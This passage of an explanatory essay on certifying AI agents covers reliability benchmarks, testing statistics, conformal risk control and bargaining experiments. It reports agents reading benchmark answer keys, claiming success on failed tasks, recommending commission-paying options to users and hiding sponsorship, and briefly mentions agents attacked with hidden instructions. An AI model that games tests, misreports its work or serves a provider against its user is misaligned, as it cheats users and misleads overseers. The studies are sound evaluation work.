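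Across all 15 models, accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability's narrower range partly reflects the scale used to measure it. Claude 3 Haiku fails four in five customer-service tasks but still scores 0.70 for reliability, because it fails consistently and does no worse when the tasks are reworded. Most of the reliability gain from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench comes from predictability, the dimension that depends most on accuracy. The lack of progress in reliability on GAIA is better evidence that models can become more capable without becoming more reliable.

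#### The same task, different results

Outcome consistency, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

The τ-bench scores on the tracker seem to come from three runs per task instead of the five described in the paper. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 60.3% matches 47 successes in 78 attempts (three runs of 26 tasks), but no number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs) gives that percentage. If there were three runs, its outcome consistency of 0.795 means that all three agreed on 20 of the 26 tasks. Together, the two scores imply that it succeeded every time on only 12 or 13 tasks, which is at most 50% of them, compared with its average accuracy of 60.3%.

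In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the data vendor Toloka reports from its own tests of business tasks that an agent that fails often gives the same wrong answer when it retries. Toloka also found that models from rival companies failed the same task in the same way and still reported success. If that holds more widely, a certifier can't treat agreement between two runs, or between two models, as proof that an answer is right.

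#### Faults and rewording

Most agents handled technical faults almost perfectly, though the test may have been easy. The researchers set the fault rate at 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a fault would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls. A certifier should record how many faults the agent had to handle itself.

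Rewording caused more trouble, with robustness to paraphrase ranging from 0.76 to 0.96 across the models. The latest models have generally improved only modestly. Several models lost far more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues explain that a reworded booking request still leads to a small set of valid actions, whereas an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may pursue a completely different search.

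The paraphrases also need checking. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a paraphrase of it mentions France and Paris, which gives away the first steps. For the tariff agent, people should confirm that each rewording leaves the correct action unchanged. "Get us off this tariff" may be more urgent than "see if there's a better tariff", and an agent would be right to treat them differently.

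#### Confidence

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models were generally the best. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33 for calibration and GPT-5.2 scored 0.73. Discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, did not improve as steadily. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' average scores over both benchmarks range from 0.54 to 0.75, and on GAIA some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

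GPT-5.2 shows why a certifier needs both measures. Its discrimination on τ-bench was 0.57, and its Brier score of about 0.69 is below the 0.75 it would have scored by reporting 50% confidence every time. A household can't use confidence scores like these to choose which of an agent's decisions to check. The researchers also asked for confidence after the task was over, whereas the tariff agent has to judge its confidence before it signs, while it can still hand the decision back.

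#### Broken rules

Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku committed a violation in about 64% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in about 5%. The most common violation across all models was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund. Severe violations were rare, but GPT-5.2's violations had an average severity of 0.625, between medium and high, so a low rate does not show that the remaining errors are minor.

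Wrong amounts are a serious problem for an agent that handles money, but they are easy to check. Ordinary software can recalculate the tariff agent's exit fee and forecast saving, look up the supplier's licence, and block the signature if anything is wrong. The certifier should then test the agent and the checking software together, because the household will use them together.

### Errors in the answer key

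A benchmark can also define success incorrectly. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the verified tasks, some answer keys listed the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy prohibited it from canceling. Some requests were ambiguous, and some were impossible because they involved dates that had already passed.

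Such errors in the answer key can cause an agent that follows the policy to fail and one that breaks it to pass. They also distort the other measures, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. In an earlier run with a reasoning version of GPT-5.2, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page reports 51.6% accuracy on all 50 tasks, and the corresponding page for the 26 verified tasks reports 67.7%. Calibration was also higher on the verified tasks, at 0.81 compared with 0.68. Faulty keys may not explain the whole difference, because the verified tasks may also be easier.

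Agents can find the answers, too. When the Princeton group audited its GAIA software, it found the correct answers in a folder the agent could read, and the benchmark's name in the file paths. Agents had also gone to websites that host copies of the answers. The group closed all three routes. It also fixed a fault that had lowered scores, a missing software component that made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. In December 2025 it removed another agent from its τ-bench leaderboard because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test, according to Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

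In a bounded domain, a certifier can prevent much of this. Two people can separately work out the correct action for each test case from the written specification. If they disagree, either the case is bad or a rule is unclear. The answer key must also allow asking the person as a correct answer. For example, if the only better offer is a 24-month contract, a tariff agent that consults the household has succeeded, even though it hasn't switched tariffs. Pan and colleagues likewise count a system as reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the matter to a person.

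### How far the results reach

The experiment used one agent design per benchmark. The same model could have a different reliability profile in a design with different tools or checking steps, so the scores describe particular combinations of model and software. They can't be used to certify another product built on the same model. Turning off randomness may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

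The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, which is older than many of the models it judged, and the researchers acknowledge that AI judges have reliability problems. A certifier could have people review a sample of the judge's decisions, including some tasks where it found no violation. A program could replace the judge for most of the tariff agent's rules.

Nobody in the experiment tried to deceive or attack the agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes robustness to engineered attacks from robustness to faults, altered environments and reworded instructions. A high score in this experiment is therefore not evidence that the tariff agent would resist manipulation by a dishonest supplier.

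The tracker also has no results for models newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many developers' models, runs its own tests on a successor to τ-bench. GPT-5.1 has the highest average accuracy on its *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, at 80.0%, even though the list includes much newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Newer agents may have stopped improving at this kind of work, or errors in the benchmark may be holding their scores down. Average accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the newer models are more consistent.

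### Whether greater capability makes these tests redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models would make separate measures of reliability unnecessary only at perfect accuracy, which current agents have not reached on realistic tasks. An agent that succeeded at every task would also be consistent, and it could safely claim complete confidence. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, because one always fails on the same identifiable tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep making benchmarks harder as models improve.

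The objection is stronger for consistency than their reply suggests. At 80% average accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it adds a lot of information. At 99%, it cannot fall below 0.96 (0.98²), so the certifier would learn little from a separate consistency score for an agent that accurate in a narrow domain.

But an agent that is very accurate on a fixed set of tasks may be less accurate when people phrase their requests differently or a supplier changes its website. The remaining 1% of cases could also include severe errors.

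## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose a tester runs the invented tariff agent through 100 switches and sees no severe error. An agent that makes a severe error in one switch out of 50 would pass this test 13% of the time, so the result supports only a weak claim. To make a stronger claim, a certifier has to choose a maximum error rate and a level of confidence that the agent stays below it. Here the certifier wants to claim with 95% confidence that the tariff agent makes fewer than one severe error per 1,000 switches.

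### From test results to an upper bound

Imagine an agent exactly at the limit, which avoids a severe error in 99.9% of switches. If the test cases are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict another, its chance of getting through $n$ cases without a severe error is $0.999^n$. The certifier wants an agent this bad to pass no more than 5% of the time:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

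Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies the same formula to self-driving cars, writing it as $n = \ln(1-C)/\ln(R)$, where $C$ is the confidence and $R$ is the chance of no failure in one mile. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate, a shortcut that appears in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Weaker claims need much less testing. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 failure-free runs are enough to support a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

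The 95% means that an agent exactly at the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the tested agent is good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

If the agent makes one severe error, the certifier needs more cases. The chance of at most one error has to be no more than 5%:

$$0.999^n + n(0.001)(0.999)^{n-1} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 4{,}740$$

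Allowing two errors raises the number of cases to about 6,300. The certifier must choose one of these plans before testing starts. A tester who runs 2,995 cases, sees one error and then continues to 4,740 gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent at the limit would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *CORE-RL* recommends adding cases only while certification still looks feasible, which saves effort but requires a bound that allows for repeated checks. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses such a bound, known as an anytime-valid bound.

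A good agent can also fail the test. One that makes a severe error in only 1 of 10,000 switches has a 26% chance of making at least one in 2,995 cases. It has only an 8% chance of making more than one in 4,740, so its developer may prefer the longer test. Because failing either test doesn't prove that an agent is bad, *AgentAssay* (2026) allows a third verdict, "inconclusive". In its example, an agent needs a success rate of 85% and succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the trials don't show whether the agent meets the requirement.

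An agent can meet its reliability claim and still do a lot of harm. At one severe error per 1,000 switches, a million switches would produce about 1,000 severe errors. A household that switched every quarter for ten years would have a 3.9% chance of at least one.

### When cases are not independent

Finding 3,000 different households is hard, so a tester may prefer to take 30 cases from each of 100. But cases from one household share its meter, its records and its way of phrasing requests. If the agent misreads that household's contract once, it will probably misread it again. The usual adjustment for clustered data is

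$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of cases, $m$ is the number from each household, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same household. The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent cases that would give roughly the same information. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 cases are equivalent to 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 770, independent cases. If none of the 3,000 contains a severe error, the upper bound is about 0.4%, four times the target.

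Taking more cases from the same 100 households would barely help, because at this correlation all the cases from those households together are worth at most 1,000 independent cases. The tester needs about 390 households with 30 cases each, or about 3,000 with one case each. This adjustment is approximate. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a test with no errors, but can estimate it roughly from milder errors, which are more common.

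Pan and colleagues show how clustering can mislead, using two years of Californian records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode. Waymo's cars seemed to do this slightly less often per mile over time. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and after allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

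Test cases must also be statistically representative of real use, or the results won't predict a program's reliability in use (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*). But a representative sample contains few rare cases. Suppose 1% of switches involve a household that depends on medical equipment. Only about 30 of 3,000 random cases will involve such a household, and 30 error-free cases show only that the error rate for these households is below about 9.5%. The agent could wrongly switch 9% of them and still meet its overall target.

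The certifier should therefore test those households separately, in larger numbers, and set a separate limit for them. It can then weight each group's results by that group's share of real use to get an overall figure, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests.

### Trading decisions for accuracy

An agent can lower its error rate by deferring the decisions it is least sure about. The table shows 10,000 invented decisions. If the tariff agent never deferred, it would choose the wrong tariff in 500 of them, all ordinary errors rather than severe ones.

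| Confidence the agent needs to act | Share of decisions it takes | Errors | Error rate among decisions taken | Errors as a share of all decisions | Smallest deferral that could achieve this error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 80% | 90% | 270 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 75% | 90 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| 95% | 60% | 30 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 30% | 6 | 0.2% | 0.06% | 4.8% |

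The last column uses a formula from Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*:

$$\text{minimum deferral} = \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

Here $\mu$ is the error rate without deferral and $\alpha$ is the target error rate among the decisions the agent takes. An agent reaches this minimum only if it would have got every deferred decision wrong. The agent in the table defers 25% of its decisions to reduce its error rate to 1.2%, when deferring 3.8% could have been enough, because its confidence poorly predicts which decisions are wrong. If it could better distinguish wrong decisions from right ones, it would not need to ask the household most of those questions.

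Kotte applied the formula to six fairly small open-weight models. On one set of questions, they failed to give the expected answer about 80% of the time on average, so no method could have cut the error rate to 10% without deferring at least 78% of the questions. A certifier can do this calculation before anyone designs a deferral rule.

Deferral also makes testing longer. If the claim covers only the decisions the agent makes itself, and it makes 60% of them, the tester needs about 5,000 cases to get 3,000 that count. The tester should set the confidence threshold using separate cases, because a threshold tuned to the test cases will make the agent look better than it is. The certificate should state the share of decisions the agent makes alongside its error rate, since an agent that defers almost everything could otherwise look excellent. Some deferrals are required however confident the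 agent is, such as asking before any switch for a household that depends on medical equipment.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing such a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that operates a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each tap or swipe before it happens. If the score is low enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise another model recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping.

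To set the threshold, the tester collects $n$ calibration cases and labels each proposed action as harmful or not. For each possible threshold $\tau$, the tester counts the harmful actions that the agent would have carried out, $H(\tau)$, and then picks the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{H(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

Adding 1 counts the next, unseen case as a harmful action that went ahead. With 999 calibration cases, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions if the limit $\alpha$ is 1%, and none if it is 0.1%.

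This guarantee needs only 999 cases for a 0.1% limit, compared with 2,995 in the earlier calculation, because it is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it holds on average over both the calibration data and the next case. A tester who draws an unrepresentative calibration set may therefore get a threshold that lets through too much. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss no more than 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many single splits probably exceeded 10%. A certifier who wants 95% confidence in one particular agent still has to test it on fresh cases after setting the threshold.

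The limit also applies to harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the agent hands back. A household might expect it to cover only the actions the agent carries out. Feng and colleagues describe it that way too, writing that setting $\alpha$ to 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions on average, but their formula divides by all proposals. An agent that carried out a tenth of its proposals and did harm in a tenth of those would meet the 1% limit.

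The method can't be applied directly to the error rate among actions taken, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. That error rate can rise if the stricter threshold removes mostly good actions. Kotte bounds the error rate among accepted answers, but the simplest bound Kotte compares, Hoeffding's, is very loose for rare errors. With that bound, supporting a 0.1% limit with 95% confidence would take about 1.8 million error-free decisions.

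#### When the person, the prices or the model change

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, which roughly means that the next case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. This assumption fails when a household buys an electric car, suppliers introduce a new kind of tariff or the developer replaces the model.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that if the original limit is $\alpha$, the average rate under the new conditions is at most $\alpha + d$. Here $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new conditions. Suppose 2% of switches now involve a kind of tariff that was absent from the calibration cases, and nothing else has changed. Then $d$ is 2%, and a limit of 0.1% becomes 2.1%. The agent may handle the new tariffs well, but the calibration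 provides no evidence that it does.

When Kotte moved deferral thresholds from one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. The models' error rates without deferral were already above the target, which made failure more likely.

Separate limits for the most serious errors seem to help. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) replayed recorded runs of agents attacked with hidden malicious instructions, and compared one overall limit with separate limits for high-stakes details, such as an action's target and the credentials used. When the attacks or models changed, the separate limits always held, while compliance under the single limit was 42.5 percentage points lower. However, the separate limits also led to a high rate of unnecessary interventions, at 30.6%. For the tariff agent, a certifier could set separate limits for missing consent and for unlicensed suppliers.

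An agent can also become more cautious when conditions look unfamiliar. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a threshold for each known set of conditions and uses a conservative one for anything else. This depends on the agent detecting that conditions have changed, so a certified agent still needs monitoring in use.

### Targets that tests alone can't support

Cutting the permitted error rate tenfold requires about ten times as many error-free cases. The table assumes 95% confidence. The third column also assumes 30 cases per household with a correlation of 0.1.

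| Maximum rate of severe errors | Independent error-free cases | Households needed at 30 cases each | Severe errors permitted in a million switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 39 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 390 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 3,900 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 390,000 | 1 |

Self-driving cars show how much testing is needed when failures are very rare. Road crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles,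 or about 400 years for the same fleet.

A reply on a safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, could cover the same distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that size is closer to a public release than a test.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar result for aircraft. If software is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure. But they make an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. In their calculations, a system that handles one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second.

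The tariff agent is slow in this sense, as it switches at most once a quarter. If a simulated switch takes a minute, 1,000 computers could run three million in about 50 hours. It is harder to find three million realistic cases and know the right answer to each. If the answer key is wrong in one case out of 10,000, it contains 300 mistakes, far too many to test a claim of one error in a million. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) makes this point about software generally. Cheap computing has made very long tests possible, so doubts about the test software and the answer key now matter more.

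According to their 1993 paper, if a program has run for some time without failing, and nobody has any other reason to trust it, it has only a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. By that reasoning, 3,000 error-free switches would give the tariff agent an even chance of completing another 3,000 without an error, and about a 0.3% chance of completing a million. To believe the agent is much more reliable than that, a certifier needs good reasons before the test begins.

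### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says such claims must be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

Hard limits on what an agent can do usually reduce the testing needed the most. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows how proving that part of a program is safe reduces the testing needed for the rest. If $w$ is the share of cases that the proof doesn't cover and $p_R$ is the failure rate among them, the overall failure rate is $w \times p_R$. Suppose software blocks any signature that breaks the rules on licences, contract length or recorded consent. Severe errors then remain possible only in switches for households with doubtful medical information, which are 5% of all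 switches. To keep the overall rate of severe errors below 0.1%, the rate in that group must be below 2%, which 149 independent error-free cases from the group are enough to show with 95% confidence.

The saving depends on the checks being right. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. The licence register could be out of date, or the 5% could be an underestimate. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting evidence of how often supposedly proven properties turn out to be false.

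A developer's record of reliable agents is only limited evidence that its next agent will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five good agents, that is 6/7, or about 86%, assuming the new agent is much like the old ones.

Staged release adds evidence while limiting the harm. After 3,000 error-free tests, a certifier might allow the tariff agent into 1,000 homes for a year. If every home switched each quarter, the agent would make 4,000 switches, and at the 0.1% limit about four severe errors would be expected. If no severe errors occurred, and the switches were independent, the bound would fall to about 0.04%. This works only if the agent stays the same throughout and somebody would notice a severe error. A household that was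 wrongly switched might not complain until its next bill, or might never complain.

The case also has to list the assumptions behind its numbers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that people may treat statistical certificates for agents as unconditional safety claims, even though the certificates depend on assumptions that audits don't test. For the tariff agent, these would include assumptions about the correlation within households, the accuracy of the answer key and the mix of tariffs on the market.

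### Choosing the acceptable error rate

These calculations leave open how many errors to accept. One option is to require the agent to do better than the person would alone. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Likewise, if households often choose badly or never switch, an imperfect tariff agent could still leave them better off.

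Proving a modest improvement can take a lot of testing, though. Suppose households make severe errors in 0.1% of their own switches and the agent makes them in 0.05%. The agent would get through 2,995 cases without a severe error only 22% of the time, and a tester would need about 20,000 cases for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Comparisons take many runs even when failures are common. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) finds that identifying the best of several actions takes hundreds or thousands of runs of each when their success rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points.

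An agent that chooses tariffs better than the average household may still be more dangerous for some households than choosing for themselves. A family with a home ventilator is unlikely to forget about it when choosing a tariff, but an agent might overlook it.

A human broker is in some ways a fairer comparison, because the household hands over the decision in both cases and the law already requires an agent to show normal competence. But the comparison requires knowing how often brokers fail. Even for road accidents, which officials record, Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes are missing from the official figures. Brokers also tend to make mistakes separately, whereas one software fault can affect every customer at once.

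The alternative is an absolute ceiling on harm. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If a regulator would tolerate ten severe errors a year from tariff agents that make a million switches a year, the maximum error rate is 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 independent error-free cases. The permitted rate would halve if the number of switches doubled.

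Developers should keep looking for ways to reduce risk even after an agent meets the ceiling. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, discusses the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", and warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Asking every household about medical equipment takes little effort, so the tariff agent should do it even if it would meet its target without asking.

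Comparison with a broker suits ordinary errors, which cost a few pounds and which households can often correct. For severe errors, a ceiling is better because it takes account of how many people use the agent. A limit of 1 in 1,000 might be tolerable for a trial in 1,000 homes but not for a service that makes a million switches a year. Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting a looser target early in a system's life as a socio-political decision about risk. Neither the developer nor the tester should make that decision alone.

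## Testing whether the agent serves the person's interests

The invented tariff agent could meet every error limit and still serve a household badly. It might correctly identify that the household wants a fixed price and sign the right kind of contract every time, but save £70 a year when a better agent would have saved £110. The saving is above the £60 minimum, so the agent has broken no rule, and the household never learns what it missed. The agent may be bad at bargaining, its provider (the company that runs it) may earn a commission from one supplier, or a supplier may have found a way to make a poor offer look good. Tests of fidelity and reliability can miss these problems because the tester usually gives the agent a fixed set of offers and doesn't check what else the household could have had.

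### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.

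Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one version's deals were carried out, and participants didn't know which version it was until they had completed a survey. That version used only Opus and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to exchange the goods. Across all four versions, the agents made 782 deals.

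| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for an item, as seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for an item, as buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. The price effects are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

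Instructions mattered much less than the model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After allowing for that, Anthropic found no significant effect. A household probably can't make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain aggressively.

The participants had volunteered, worked for the company that made the agents, and were trading with colleagues, so a market of strangers and businesses could turn out differently. Anthropic also notes that deals were not assigned at random, so the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Still, other experiments also found an advantage for larger models. In simulated supply-chain bargaining, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the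 two swapped roles. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models bargained better as both buyers and sellers, and that the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's.

That last result is a problem for certifiers, because an agent's bargaining strength depends partly on who it faces. A tariff agent that bargains as well as today's suppliers could start losing money for households when the suppliers upgrade their software. The specification can avoid much of the problem by letting the agent choose only among published tariffs, but households would then lose any discount it might have negotiated.

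### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

The people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. They also ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

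The 17 to 11 split ($p = 0.345$) fits a modest preference for the better agent as well as it fits no preference at all, so it doesn't show that people can't tell the difference. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. Still, a certifier who relied on the fairness ratings would have passed both models.

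An agent can also match its principal's taste without being useful. One Project Deal agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had predicted his taste very accurately, but nobody had told it that he didn't need another snowboard.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search page, which put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

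People who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, but no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. In the persuasion group, only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. These results suggest that satisfaction reflects the conversation more than the choice. Fell found that people who helped to build their energy agents were also overconfident, but for a different reason.

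The experiment doesn't show that persuasion made people worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in place of the chosen book, people kept the books they had been persuaded to choose about as often as other books. But the sponsored books were picked at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. A supplier, by contrast, may pay to promote a tariff because it wouldn't win on price.

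### When the provider has interests of its own

An agent may be loyal to the company that deploys it instead of to the user, which Riedl and Desai call the agentic loyalty problem. In their example, a shopping agent paid $450 for an item when the same item was on sale for $425. The provider can cause this with one line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every request and that users normally don't see. OpenAI's published rules for its models, in the February 2025 version that Riedl and Desai examined, put the platform's and developer's instructions ahead of the user's. An agent could therefore be disloyal to the user by following those rules.

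Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that loyalty requires more, because the $450 purchase was helpful and did no apparent harm, yet the user lost $25 that a human agent would have had to pass on. A conflict can also arise without any such payment. They imagine an agent that picks the more expensive of two identical phonographs because it was trained to favour sellers who oppose animal cruelty. Some buyers would approve, but the developer would be spending buyers' money on its own values without asking them.

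Models vary widely in how readily they go along with a provider's interests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models recommend one of two flights. The system prompt suggested, without insisting, that the model favour certain airlines that paid the company a commission, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the better-known models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to well-off users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49%.

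A model that handles one kind of conflict of interest well may handle another badly. Claude 4.5 Opus had one of the lower rates of recommending the expensive flight, but in a separate test it failed 98% of the time to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored. Wu and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own test. Developers have since released newer models, and the experiment did not measure how often companies ask for such favours.

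#### Influence through the questions

A provider can also influence the choice through the questions the agent asks before it compares any offers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair A is much better on the feature the shopper cares about most, pair B is more comfortable, and the two are equal on battery life. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. The shopper may honestly answer "comfort", and the assistant then recommends B, which is consistent with that answer and doesn't require anyone to lie.

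Li tested this with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. One model wrote the question, and a separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, made the choice. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale, while asking it to stay helpful, didn't change that rate. Explicitly telling it to leave out the rival's main strength raised the rate to 70%. An AI judge checked 20 of those conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the evidence, although five of the recommended products were clearly worse for the shopper.

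The study is small and artificial, and only the explicit instruction did any harm. But it shows why an auditor who reads the agent's final reasoning could miss the problem. If the tariff agent asks a household whether it prefers green electricity or good customer service, but never asks about price rises, the agent's choice of tariff may look well justified.

### Whether a provider can owe loyalty

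*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes treating conversational agents as digital fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or physician, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. A digital fiduciary would act in the user's best interests, protect their private information, and disclose conflicts of interest, or refuse to advise when a conflict is serious enough.

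Erickson gives two replies to the objection that software is a tool and so can't owe anyone a duty of loyalty. The more persuasive one is that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the agent. The other is that an agent that advises people across many parts of their lives is unlike a tool such as a hammer.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) develops that second reply. The developer controls how an assistant behaves and can change it at any time, while users can't inspect its training or check whose interests it serves. To be a fiduciary, though, the developer must have undertaken to act in the user's interest, and the user must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Control alone isn't enough, since employers have it over their employees. Lange argues that a company can give such an undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for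 the user. The company then owes duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. If several companies share control, each owes the duties that go with its part. For instance, a company that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in how it sets them.

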